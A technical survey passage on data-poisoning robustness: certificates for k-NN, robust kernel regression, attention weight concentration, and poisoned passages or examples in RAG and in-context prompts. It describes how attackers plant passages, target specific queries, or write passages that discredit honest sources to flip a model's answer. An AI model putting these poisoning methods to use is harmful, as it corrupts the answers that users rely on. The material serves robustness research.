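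*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2022) works out how many items an attacker must insert to change a k-NN prediction. The method relabels the k nearest neighbours with the attacker's answer, one at a time from the farthest inwards, until the vote changes. If this takes c relabellings, the attacker must plant at least c items closer to the query than the original neighbour in place k − c + 1. Ties aside, c is never more than half of k, rounded up.

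The order of the neighbours therefore matters as well as the count. In a 4–1 vote, two insertions are enough if the dissenting neighbour is among the three nearest, because both displace majority neighbours. If the dissenter is fourth or fifth, one of the two insertions displaces it instead, so the attacker needs three.

Silent passages can absorb insertions in the same way. If the two nearest of five passages state the answer and the other three are silent, two planted passages tie the vote and three win it. If the two that state the answer are instead fourth and fifth, one planted passage ties the vote and two win it. The certificate gives zero in both cases because it is calculated for the worst arrangement and the stronger attacker.

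### Evidence from image classifiers

Jia and colleagues tested their certificates on the training sets of MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (50,000 small colour photographs). They measured certified accuracy, a guaranteed minimum for the share of test images that a method labels correctly, whatever an attacker does with a given number of poisoned examples. They compared the neighbour rules with two defences that take a vote among classifiers. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, and Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) trains each one on a separate part.

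Both neighbour rules beat bagging and DPA on both datasets after all methods were tuned to have similar accuracy when not under attack. When the attacker could poison 1,000 MNIST examples, the radius rule's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to how many votes each poisoned example can corrupt. It can corrupt only one vote under a neighbour rule, but in bagging it can corrupt the vote of every classifier whose sample includes it. In DPA, an altered example can corrupt two votes because it may move from one part of the data to another.

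*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives a different explanation. The neighbour rules measured distance with hand-designed image features, which already capture much of what makes two images alike. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's classifiers the same features, along with a radius rule, DPA became about as robust as the neighbour methods. This suggests that much of the robustness comes from the similarity measure. Jia and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Switching to features from CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, raised k-NN's certified accuracy on CIFAR10 by 43.0% at 500 poisoned examples. A better encoder puts more examples with the right label near the query, which widens the margin.

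The attacks that matter most for retrieval are instance-targeted, where the attacker knows which query to corrupt. Gao and colleagues measured how many changes k-NN could withstand on MNIST under such attacks. The number rose almost linearly with k, whether the attacker replaced or inserted examples, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly. With a large k, k-NN still labelled about 80% of test digits correctly when the attacker could make 100 changes for each one. Deleting examples was a much weaker attack, presumably because the next-nearest image replaces the deleted one and usually shows the same digit.

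Gao and colleagues also show how much an attacker gains from choosing a target. They study the task of learning a straight boundary between two classes when the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, such as one example in a thousand. Earlier work had found a learning method whose error under an untargeted attack stays roughly proportional to that fraction. A targeted attacker can make any otherwise accurate learner get almost any chosen case wrong by concentrating the same number of false labels in a narrow band around that case. Both attacks poison the same share of the dataset, but the targeted attack contaminates the data near the chosen case far more heavily.

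### Testing a prediction exactly

A prediction that a certificate doesn't cover may still be robust. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, built a tool that tries to prove either that a prediction is robust or that it is vulnerable. A prediction is vulnerable if removing up to n possibly poisoned items from the training set could have changed it.

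Checking every subset of a large dataset is infeasible, but for a fixed k and at most n removals, only the k + n nearest items can affect the vote. With k = 5 and n = 2, a store of a million passages has only seven to consider. There are 28 ways to remove one or two of those seven, compared with about 500 billion for the whole store.

On MNIST with n = 180, the tool proved 75% of predictions robust, found removals that changed another 23%, and left 2% undecided. On CIFAR10 with n = 150, it proved 36% robust and found removals that changed the other 64%. Jia and colleagues' certificate settled only 10% of the CIFAR10 cases, although it also covers altered items, which the tool does not.

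Li and colleagues also describe an indirect attack that the certificate does not cover. Implementations of k-NN often choose k by testing several values on the training data. A poisoned item far from the query can change the chosen k, say from 3 to 5, and so change the prediction without being a neighbour. A RAG system is vulnerable to this if its developer tunes k on an already poisoned store, but not if k is preset.

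### Several questions at once

Joint certification uses the fact that an attacker who can alter only a limited number of items may be able to change either of two answers but not both. Suppose two questions have different leading answers, each with a margin of 5, and the attacker can alter three items. Each answer is vulnerable when considered separately, since 5 − 2 × 3 is below zero.

Altering an item amounts to removing one and adding another, so the attacker has three removals and three additions. Under the radius rule, the additions can reduce each margin to no lower than 2, even if all three count against both questions. Reducing each margin to zero then takes two removals per question. A stored item votes for only one answer and the two questions have different leading answers, so no single removal lowers both margins. Changing both answers would therefore take four removals, and the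 attacker has only three, so at least one answer stays the same.

Adding up separate certificates understates robustness, because each assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on one prediction. On MNIST, certifying test images jointly in groups raised the radius rule's certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned examples. The argument for grouping fails for k-NN, because an inserted item can push honest votes out of several neighbourhoods at once, even if the attacker removes nothing. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended joint certification to bagging by computing the largest number of predictions that one attack can change.

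The geometry of top-k retrieval still gives some protection when an attacker targets many questions at once. In Vartanian and colleagues' analysis, a planted item can affect a question only if it falls inside a ball around that question. If the balls do not overlap, each planted passage can affect at most one question, so an attacker with ten passages can change at most three answers when each answer takes three passages to change. Where the balls overlap, one item can affect several questions. Finding the best position for even one item is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, but approximate methods worked well in their experiments. Reducing the number of dimensions on MNIST made the attack up to 26% less effective on average and added less than 1% to the error rate.

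### Predictions for retrieval

If passages vote equally, an attack's success depends on the margin near the query, not on the size of the store. A larger store can help if it holds more passages on the same question. Wang and colleagues conjecture that if accurate prediction takes at least n clean examples, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of N. They prove this for several simple tasks, including one that resembles a store of unrelated facts. It has m possible inputs, and the label of one gives no information about the label of another. Here n grows in proportion to m, so the tolerance is proportional to N/m, the average number of items per input. A million passages on 200,000 unrelated questions average five per question, and another million on other questions would not help. A fixed k also limits the benefit of more passages on the same question, since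 the certified tolerance cannot exceed two when k = 5.

For any one question, attack success should jump when the number of poisoned neighbours reaches a threshold. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) relies on this idea when it assumes that four clean records will dilute a single poisoned one, and so starts its tests with more than one poisoned record. An average over many questions would hide the jump, because questions with different margins have different thresholds. A fair test would group questions by margin before any attack, then plot success against the number of poisoned neighbours for each group.

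Published averages fit the prediction only in part. *ADMIT* (2025), which attacks fact-checking systems, reports that success rose by 16.8 points from one planted passage to two and by 15.5 points from four to five, but by much less at the steps in between. The first jump could come from claims that few honest passages support or refute. The last is harder to explain if every passage has an equal vote, since four planted passages should already outvote the one remaining honest passage. Either that honest passage carries extra weight, or the model's own knowledge supports it.

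A larger k should raise the certified tolerance only if the added passages are correct and relevant. Suppose a store has three honest passages on a question, and they are the three nearest. With k = 3, the margin is 3 and the certified tolerance is one. Both stay the same at k = 10 if the other seven passages are silent, meaning they cast no vote. An attacker who can only insert passages needs four to win at k = 10, compared with two at k = 3, because the planted passages displace silent ones instead of honest ones. Raising k further does not increase that number. A larger k can also bring planted passages into the vote. If five of them rank fourth to eighth, they have no effect at k = 3 but win by five votes to three at k = 10.

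A lone source has a margin of 1 and a tolerance of zero, so one planted passage can tie with it and two can outvote it. This would apply to any fact that appears in only one document, such as a recent change of address or an obscure technical setting.

### Equal votes and fixed labels

The theorem assumes that each item has one vote of equal weight. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that this does not quite hold for language models. When only one or two documents contradicted a model's prior belief, distinct documents were needed to start changing the answer, and rewordings of a single document had less effect. Five paraphrases may therefore count as fewer than five votes. Unequal weights could also help the attacker if one planted passage counted for more than several honest ones.

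A certificate does not require equal votes. *FCert* (2024) classifies an image by its distances to a few labelled examples of each class and proves a tight bound on the number of poisoned examples it can withstand. In one illustration with two classes and three examples of each, the prediction stays correct after an attacker poisons one example in each class. But such a certificate depends on a rule designed to limit each item's influence, and nobody has built such a limit into an ordinary language model.

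Labels must also be fixed, and the system must recognise when two items share a label. *SMSR* (2026) describes how this can fail when a vote compares the exact wording of replies from repeated runs of an agent. The honest replies vary in phrasing, so their votes are split and a minority of near-identical false replies can win. Similarly, if a system counts three honest passages as three different answers, two matching planted passages would win.

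A more serious failure, impossible in k-NN, occurs if one passage can change another's vote. A language model reads all the passages together, so a planted one might lead it to treat the others as out of date. Under the theorem, a single insertion can lower the margin by at most two. But if the planted passage led the model to disregard the four honest ones beside it, a single insertion would turn a 5–0 vote into 0–1, lowering the margin by six.

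## When one item can outweigh the rest: kernel averages and attention

A planted passage can overturn a 5–0 vote without discrediting the other five passages if it carries more weight than all of them combined. This can't happen when every passage has an equal vote, but it can with kernel regression or attention. In a weighted average, each item contributes its share of the weight multiplied by its label, and an attacker may be able to make either factor large.

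### One label of unlimited size

If labels are numbers and the attacker may choose any number, one item with nonzero weight can move a kernel regression estimate arbitrarily far. Raising its label by Δ raises the estimate by Δ times the item's share of the weight. In the earlier example about an office on a public holiday, note E held about 1.2% of the weight. Changing its label from 0 to 1,000 raises the estimate from 0.59 to about 12.7, and a label of a million raises it to about 12,000. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) starts from this failure. The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is 1/n for an average of n items and about one half for a median.

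A finite set of answers restores a threshold. When "open" counts as 1 and "closed" as 0, no item can move the estimate by more than its own share of the weight. The margin is then a difference in weight. In the example, "open" has a total weight of 0.884 and "closed" has 0.623, so an attacker who wants "closed" must add more than 0.261. The number of planted notes this takes depends on where they lie:

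| Distance of planted notes | Weight of each | Notes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.368 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.105 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.018 | 15 |

A RAG system that answers yes or no falls in this finite case. If an agent instead averages five retrieved price quotes, the unlimited case applies, and a single extreme quote can make its answer badly wrong.

### Limiting each label's pull

Zhao and Wan keep the kernel but change how it combines the labels. There are N examples with positions in d dimensions, and each label is the value of an unknown smooth function plus noise. An attacker who knows the data, the true function and the method may replace up to q labels with anything. The estimate at a query x is the number s, within fixed limits, that minimises

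Σ K((x − X_i)/h) φ(Y_i − s)

where X_i and Y_i are an example's position and label, h is the bandwidth, and φ is the Huber loss. This loss equals u² when the error u is no larger than a threshold T, and 2T|u| − T² beyond it. With u² throughout, the minimum would be the ordinary kernel average. With |u| throughout, it would be a local median, which resists attack but gives biased estimates when the noise is lopsided. The Huber loss is a compromise between the two.

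A small case shows why this works. Suppose n honest labels near the query all equal 0, q false ones are enormous, and all have equal kernel weights. At an estimate s below T, each honest label pulls the estimate back with force 2s, and each false label pulls it away with force 2T, however large the label is. These forces balance at s = Tq/n. With T = 1, ten false labels against a hundred honest ones move the estimate by 0.1, whether each false label equals 10 or 10 million. Once q exceeds n, the honest labels cannot balance the pull at any distance, and the estimate moves towards the false labels. The breakdown point is therefore one half, counting only the labels near the query.

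For the whole problem, Zhao and Wan prove that the expected error at the worst query is at most of the order of

Tq/(Nh^d) + h + ln N/√(Nh^d)

About Nh^d examples lie within distance h of any query. If the attacker puts every false label near one query, the attack term Tq/(Nh^d) is therefore T times the local contamination. The term h is bias, the error from averaging over points where the true value differs slightly from its value at the query. The last term comes from noise.

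Widening the bandwidth therefore increases robustness but also increases bias. In two dimensions, doubling h cuts the attack term to a quarter and doubles the bias term. With T = 1 and one label in a thousand altered, raising h from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the attack term from 0.4 to 0.1 to 0.025 and raises the bias term from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.2. A RAG developer who raises k faces a similar trade-off.

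The proof also requires the kernel to be zero beyond distance h and to stay between two positive constants within it. The ratio of the larger constant to the smaller multiplies the attack term, so a larger ratio weakens the guarantee. If the nearest example can weigh a hundred times as much as the farthest one in range, the attack term is a hundred times larger than it would be with equal weights.

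### Why the attacker concentrates on one place

No method can do much better at the worst query. Zhao and Wan's minimax lower bound, a floor under the worst-case error of every possible method, is of the order of

(q/N)^(1/(d+1)) + N^(−1/(d+2))

The argument compares a function that is zero everywhere with one that is zero except for a small cone of radius r and height proportional to r. An attacker can make the two indistinguishable by altering labels only inside the cone. About Nr^d examples lie there, and because noise already makes the functions harder to tell apart, altering a fraction of them proportional to r is enough. That is on the order of Nr^(d+1) labels, so q false labels can hide or fake a cone of radius and height about (q/N)^(1/(d+1)). Choosing h of the same size gives the Huber estimator an error that matches this lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

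Zhao and Wan illustrate the effect of concentrating false labels with 10,000 points on a line, a sine curve as the true function, and a bandwidth of h = 0.05. When the attacker alters 500 labels, half around x = 0.25 and half around x = 0.75, unaltered labels remain the majority everywhere, and the Huber estimate stays much closer to the curve than the kernel average does. When the attacker alters 2,000, altered labels outnumber unaltered ones around both centres, and the Huber estimate has a tall spike at each, although 80% of all labels are unaltered. The Huber estimator performs well when the attacker scatters false labels at random.

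Zhao and Wan also bound the squared error averaged over all queries. If q is small enough, this average shrinks with more data as fast as it would without an attacker. A store can therefore score well on a broad test even when the answer to one targeted question is badly wrong.

They correct the estimate in a corrupted region using the values around it. If the true function cannot change faster than some known rate, a sharp spike must be an error, so they choose the function that stays within that rate and has the smallest total difference from the first estimate. This flattens the spikes and reduces the average error to its own lower bound, again up to logarithmic factors. In the simulations, the corrected estimate did well under random, one-sided and concentrated attacks. The guarantee for the worst single query does not improve, because it was already about as good as any method can achieve.

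Applying this repair to a RAG system would mean checking an answer against the answers to neighbouring questions. That seems poorly suited to factual questions. Questions about two patients' prescriptions may have nearly identical embeddings but quite different correct answers, so a true answer could look like a spike.

All of this assumes that examples are reasonably dense everywhere. If their density can fall towards zero, an attacker can choose an almost empty region, such as the one around a fact recorded in a single document. The only guarantee for the worst query is then the trivial one that the error stays within the limits imposed on the estimate.

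### How little the bound gives in high dimension

The exponents depend on the dimension d, which is in the hundreds for text embeddings. If an attacker alters one label in a million, the poisoning term (q/N)^(1/(d+1)) is 10^(−6/(d+1)), ignoring all constants. The table compares this with the clean-data term for a million examples and with the poisoning term when the attacker alters a thousand labels in a million.

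| Dimensions d | Poisoning term, 1 false label in a million | Clean-data term, N = 1 million | Poisoning term, 1,000 false labels in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

In one dimension, the bound depends clearly on the number of false labels. One false label adds a tenth as much error as the limited amount of clean data does, and a thousand add about three times as much as the limited data. At d = 100, the clean-data and attack terms are both close to 1, and the number of false labels barely changes the bound. Halving the clean-data term would require a store 2^102 (about 5 × 10^30) times as large. Because the bound at this dimension allows a method to be wrong nearly everywhere even without an attacker, it cannot distinguish a safe store from a vulnerable one.

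Text retrieval could still be robust despite this bound, which is for the hardest smooth function and for data that fill all d dimensions. Real embeddings probably occupy far fewer. But we cannot use this formula to calculate how many poisoned passages a store with 384-dimensional embeddings can tolerate.

The attacker in the theorem also differs from one who poisons a document store. Zhao and Wan's attacker changes labels but does not move the examples, so a query with ten examples nearby can have at most ten false labels nearby. A RAG attacker chooses where to put the planted passages, and so can fill an empty region or place a passage closer to the question than any genuine one, which gives it more weight.

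### A score gap of ln n

The next calculation is an illustration of the same problem in attention, not a measurement. An attention head compares n clean items, all with the same score, and one poisoned item whose score is higher by g. After the exponential, the poisoned item's share of the weight is

e^g / (e^g + n)

It passes one half when g exceeds ln n.

| Clean items n | Score gap needed for half the weight |
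|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 2.20 |
| 99 | 4.60 |

In an equal vote, an attacker facing 99 honest items instead of 4 would need about 25 times as many poisoned items. In a weighted vote, a single poisoned item needs a score gap only 3.3 times as large. More poisoned items can also make up for lower scores, and vice versa. With m poisoned items and n honest ones, the required gap is ln(n/m), so doubling m lowers it by 0.69.

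Limiting how far scores can differ restores a minimum on the number of poisoned items an attacker needs. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, outweighing n clean items takes more than n·e^(−δ) poisoned ones. At δ = 0, the poisoned items must be a majority. For vectors of length 1 with 64 entries, δ is 0.25, and outweighing four clean items still takes four poisoned ones. At δ = 5.7, one poisoned item can match the weight of about 300 clean ones.

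That last value comes from real models. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and recorded the spread of scores in every attention head. The spread averaged 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion one. They also prove that no item's share of the weight can exceed e^δ/n, where δ is the spread and n is the number of items, so for a fixed spread the maximum share shrinks as the input grows. In an average head of the smaller model, a single token can get at most about 7% of the weight. However, the widest spread in that model was 14.78, far above the 8.29 that one token needs to outweigh 4,000 others, so some heads could in principle give nearly all their weight to one token.

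These figures are for single tokens, but a passage contains many. In a prompt with ten passages of 100 tokens each, a lone token needs a gap of about 6.9 to take half the weight. If all the tokens in one passage score higher than the rest, a gap of about 2.2 is enough for the passage to take half. Real attacks may fall anywhere between these cases. Taking half the weight in one head may not decide the answer, because a model has hundreds of heads and their outputs pass through further layers.

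Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, measured attention to ten retrieved passages when one was poisoned. They averaged the attention from the answer's tokens over all heads and layers. Honest passages received roughly equal attention, with slightly more for the last ones, which is consistent with a nearly flat kernel that would give honest passages equal weight. In successful attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the poisoned passage's most-attended token received 2.6 to 6 times as much weight as the most-attended token of an honest passage.

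If whole passages differed by the same ratios, the poisoned one would hold between 22% and 40% of the weight. That is well above an equal share of 10% but less than half, yet these attacks succeeded. Perhaps a few decisive heads favoured the poisoned passage far more than the average head did, or perhaps the honest passages did not all support the same answer. It is also unclear whether the attention causes the false answer, because a model that has begun to state a false answer will attend to the passage containing it. Choudhary and colleagues use attention only as a proxy for influence and make no causal claim. They also optimised poisoned passages to draw less conspicuous attention, and these succeeded in up to 35% of trials against a filter that removes passages drawing conspicuous attention.

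### Does training make attention steep?

Training seems to concentrate attention even when spreading it would solve the task equally well. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, prove this for a simplified attention head in which the scores and values are free parameters. Training starts from equal weights and minimises the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. If an item's value helps slightly more than average, its score rises and it gets more weight. The extra weight makes its value improve faster, which raises its score again. In the limit, one item has all the weight, although many other solutions would fit just as well.

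Concentration is slow because the force behind it grows only with the logarithm of training time. With squared error instead of logistic loss, training finishes before concentration is complete. The proof also assumes that the gradient always points along the target direction, which is not guaranteed in a full transformer.

Varre and colleagues then built an almost direct test of equal voting. They divided a vocabulary into separate sets, one per class, and drew every token of an input from the set for the input's class. Each token alone was enough to identify the class, so the vote was unanimous. Changing one token still easily reversed the prediction of a softmax model with one layer and one head. The effect gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. In a large model, an attacker would have to dominate the attention of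 many heads at once.

Large models do show this concentration. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately. Heads in the softmax model put a much larger share of their weight on one token. Much of this weight may be harmless, because softmax heads often put it on the first token of the input, which someone who plants a passage in the middle of a prompt does not control.

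Steepness also depends on design and training, and accuracy is a poor guide to it. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 270-million-parameter models with and without temporarily slowing how fast the upper layers learned their queries and keys. Final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 26.3 with the slowing and 26.8 without it. When they disabled those queries and keys after training, perplexity rose by 17 in the slowed model and by 146 in the other. Two models of about equal quality can thus differ widely in how much they depend on selective attention, and presumably in how easily one item can sway them.

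*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much a small change to the prompt can affect a model's output. The theorem covers a broad class of transformers that includes most modern language models. For any tolerance ε, there is a share δ such that altering at most that share of the tokens, while keeping the last token fixed, moves the output probabilities by at most ε. δ depends on the model and on ε but not on the length of the prompt. In an experiment with a row of 190 zeros, altering one never changed the predicted next token in any model, and altering nine changed it in very few. Changes near the end of the row had the most effect.

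The theorem gives no value for δ, so it provides little assurance for short prompts. Replacing one of five passages alters about a fifth of the retrieved text, which may be far more than δ. The theorem also compares prompts position by position, and a replacement of a different length shifts everything after it. The theorem does suggest that a single planted sentence should lose influence if enough other text surrounds it, the same dilution that Veličković and colleagues prove for attention weights.

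### Robust attention

Robust statistics offers ways to average items while ignoring outliers, and researchers have built some of them into neural networks. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) does this for graph neural networks that describe each node by averaging over its neighbours. In these networks, a false link acts much like a planted passage. The paper's Soft Medoid gives each item a weight that falls exponentially with its total distance from all the others, so central items get most of the weight.

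With four clean items at 0, one poisoned item at 10, and the temperature set to 1, the plain average is 2 and the Soft Medoid is practically 0. Moving the poisoned item further away reduces its effect, because its weight shrinks faster than its distance grows. The Soft Medoid's breakdown point is one half. On two networks of scientific papers, using it made the classifier 3 and 5.5 times as robust to altered links, and 8 times as robust for nodes with few neighbours, which resemble questions with few relevant passages.

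Attention gives items unequal weights. Geisler and colleagues show that, with unequal weights, the guarantee holds only while the poisoned items have less total weight than the clean ones. If the poisoned item at 10 has a weight of 0.6 and the four clean items have 0.1 each, the ordinary weighted average is 6, but the weighted Soft Medoid is 9.2, because the method treats the poisoned item as the centre and the clean ones as outliers. In the attention example, the guarantee therefore ends once the score gap reaches ln n.

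Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, apply a similar idea inside existing transformers. An attention head's output is the point z that minimises Σ a_j‖v_j − z‖², where a_j is the attention weight and v_j the value. They replace the square with a penalty that grows more slowly, such as the Huber loss or one that is flat beyond a set distance. The head starts from its usual output, then reduces the weight of values far from the current output and averages again, typically three times. With the flat penalty, values beyond the set distance get no weight.

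Robust attention needs no retraining. On a news classification task, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms cut the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 94.2% to 19.7%. Robust attention raised accuracy under attack to 39.2%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by one point and more than doubled the running time. Hou and colleagues also report gains against altered prompt templates and jailbreak suffixes.

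Planted passages would be a harder test. The method limits the effect of unusual values but starts from the original attention weights, so a poisoned item with most of the weight still sets the centre and makes the others look unusual. A false answer may also not be an outlier, since the wrong year and the right year probably have similar values inside the model. The one passage that correctly answers an obscure question could be the outlier among nine irrelevant ones.

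### Where weighted votes and equal votes predict different results

Both versions of the voting model predict that more planted passages help the attacker. Their predictions differ for the following changes to a prompt, all else being equal.

| Change | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own attention score for a planted passage rises | No effect | Success rises, and one passage may be enough |
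| Honest passages increase from 4 to 99 | Planted passages needed to win rise from 5 to 100 | Score gap needed by one planted passage rises from 1.39 to 4.60 |
| One honest passage disappears | Same loss whichever it is | Larger loss if it had more weight |
| A model with steeper attention reads the same prompt | No effect | A single planted passage succeeds more often |

The score in the table is the language model's, not the retriever's. A fair test would therefore have to estimate each passage's weight in advance, for instance from how often the model follows it over a single honest passage, and then check whether those weights predict the model's answer when it is given ten passages.

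Weighted voting can also be tested by checking whether an added passage changes the odds between the other answers. With fixed scores, the ratio between two items' weights is e raised to the difference of their scores, so adding a third item cannot change it. Suppose three honest passages support answer A, two support B, and an attacker adds one for C. The new passage may take most of the total weight, but the odds of A against B should stay the same. If the attacker writes in the passage for C that the sources for A are outdated, and the odds then shift towards B, weighted voting with fixed scores cannot explain the shift.

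## Corrupted examples placed directly in the prompt

Researchers can leave out the retriever and write corrupted examples directly into the prompt. They then know how many examples the model reads, which answer each one supports and where it appears, so any unexpected result must come from how the model combines them.

### Repeating a true sentence until the answer changes

GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019, completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added the true statement that Nadal is not good at playing basketball before this prompt, and repeated the statement until the answer became "basketball". This took two copies in the small model (12 layers), eight in the medium one (24 layers) and eleven in the large one (36 layers). Researchers call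 this effect context hijacking.

A pure vote does not predict any of these numbers. The statement doesn't support any answer to the question, so strictly it does not count as a vote, and adding copies should have no effect. If mentioning basketball counts as a vote for it, one copy should be enough, because nothing in the prompt supports tennis. Each model's training must also have favoured "tennis", and this influence seems to have been stronger in the larger models.

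Li and colleagues explain the effect with the gradient-descent account of in-context inference. They study linear transformers, which use attention without the softmax, on a task with two labels. Each example is a vector with d entries, and its label depends on which side of a boundary it is on. The boundary differs between tasks but stays close to a typical one, which the model can memorise. Training prompts contain n correct examples. For the test prompt, they take a copy of the query, move it onto the boundary, give it the opposite label, and repeat the resulting example N times. This example is the nearest point to the query that can correctly have that label.

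A linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent, starting from the memorised boundary. The best step size turns out to be proportional to 1/(nL), ignoring logarithmic factors. Since all the copies pull the same way, each step closes roughly a fraction Nd/(nL) of the gap between the memorised prediction and the planted label. After L steps, the fraction of the gap that remains is about

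(1 − Nd/(nL))^L

The upper bound on the error rate is one constant minus another constant times this quantity. More copies raise the bound, while more layers or longer training prompts lower it.

In the formula, adding layers helps only modestly. If Nd/n is 0.5, the remaining fraction is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.59 with four, and it never exceeds 0.61 at any depth. Depth alone therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-2 medium tolerated so many more copies than GPT-2 small. The larger models are also wider and have more parameters.

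When Li and colleagues trained linear transformers on this task, accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of copies grew, and it fell more slowly in deeper models. A pure vote would have scored 0% with even one copy, because every label in the prompt was wrong for the query.

### Forcing a number

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study transformers that read 40 examples of a linear function with 20 inputs and predict its value at a new point. The attacker replaces some of the examples with false ones to force a particular wrong prediction.

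An attacker can force a single-layer linear transformer to produce any output by replacing one example in the prompt. As in kernel regression, this works if the example's label can be arbitrarily large. Anwar and colleagues prove that the attacker can also keep an ordinary label and choose the example's position in input space instead.

Eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 design were harder to control through labels. An attacker could still bring the output close to the target by changing one example's position, but an attacker limited to changing labels generally had to change several.

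Longer prompts reduced the damage from a fixed number of bad examples but not from a fixed proportion. A vote would behave the same way, so this result supports measuring an attack by its share of the relevant items. Adding layers brought no consistent gain, contrary to the hijacking theory. This may be because the coefficients in these regression tasks average zero, so the model has no memorised typical answer for extra layers to preserve.

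The attacks transferred well between small models of three and six layers but poorly between larger ones, even when two models differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks designed for gradient descent made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but didn't make them output the chosen number. If two models computed the same average of the same examples, a prompt that made one output the chosen number would also work on the other. The share of bad examples may therefore predict how vulnerable a model is, but not which example will cause the error.

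Models trained on attacked prompts with three altered examples became considerably more resistant to attacks that altered seven. A shorter round of this training on an already trained model worked about as well as including it from the start.

Random errors also do more harm when the labels are numbers. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) added noise to 10 of 39 labels, and predictions became much worse wherever the noisy examples appeared in the prompt. With only two possible labels, random errors tend to cancel. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on clean queries in one setting with 20% of the context labels flipped, and good accuracy in another with 40%. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) attributes this tolerance to averaging, in which correctly labelled examples reinforce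 one another while random errors point in different directions.

### When most of the examples are bad

A majority vote fails once more than half the votes are false. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also fail past this point. Some of the paper's examples contain an extra pattern, the outlier, and have unreliable labels. In a version with film reviews, the outlier is the phrase "James Bond".

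For a linear transformer with one layer, they prove accurate prediction only when the outliers' share p is below one half. The number of examples the model needs grows roughly as p/(0.5 − p)², so it needs 4.5 times as many at p = 0.45 as at p = 0.40, and over 120 times as many at p = 0.49. A vote that counts every example equally has the same difficulty, since a narrow majority is hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample.

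Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, multiplies each example's contribution by a learned gate. After training, the gate is close to zero for examples that contain an outlier. In simulations, a Mamba layer made errors on fewer than 1% of queries even when nearly 80% of the examples contained outliers. Softmax attention also did well when more than half of the examples contained outliers. The table gives the accuracy of three-layer transformers when the outliers are placed randomly.

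| Share of outliers | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 95.6% |

The position of the outliers mattered mainly for Mamba, whose gate gives more weight to recent examples. When half the examples contained outliers, Mamba's accuracy was 99.7% with those examples furthest from the query and 82.7% with them closest. Softmax attention stayed above 99% in both cases.

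These models had trained on prompts with similar outliers, and the proof for Mamba requires any new outlier to resemble those seen in training. So a model can exceed the limit of one half when some feature distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones. Passages that an attacker writes to look legitimate lack such a feature.

### Early attacks on language models

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, attacked language models by changing the text of the examples while leaving the labels correct. They replaced up to five words in each example with near-synonyms, chosen to disturb a model's internal activity as much as possible. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. GPT-4's fell from 95.1% to 81.5%, although the researchers had chosen the words using Llama 2.

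A vote over correct labels shouldn't fail like this. Llama 2's score is also far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the model may often have stopped giving valid labels.

Accuracy fell by more than 7% when He and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the pool from which they drew the examples, and by 15% when they poisoned a fifth. If the attack worked only when at least three of the five examples in the prompt were poisoned, the losses would have been below 1 point and about 4 points. The measured losses were closer to proportional to the poisoned share of the pool and showed no sign of a majority threshold.

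### Why random labels are a problem for the voting model

He et al. also replaced each label with a random one as a baseline. Llama 2 still labelled 82.1% of film reviews correctly, and GPT-4 92.5%, although random labels should reduce a model to guessing if labels act as votes. Work from 2022 had already found that random labels barely reduced accuracy, and many researchers concluded that examples mainly show a model the format and topic of the task.

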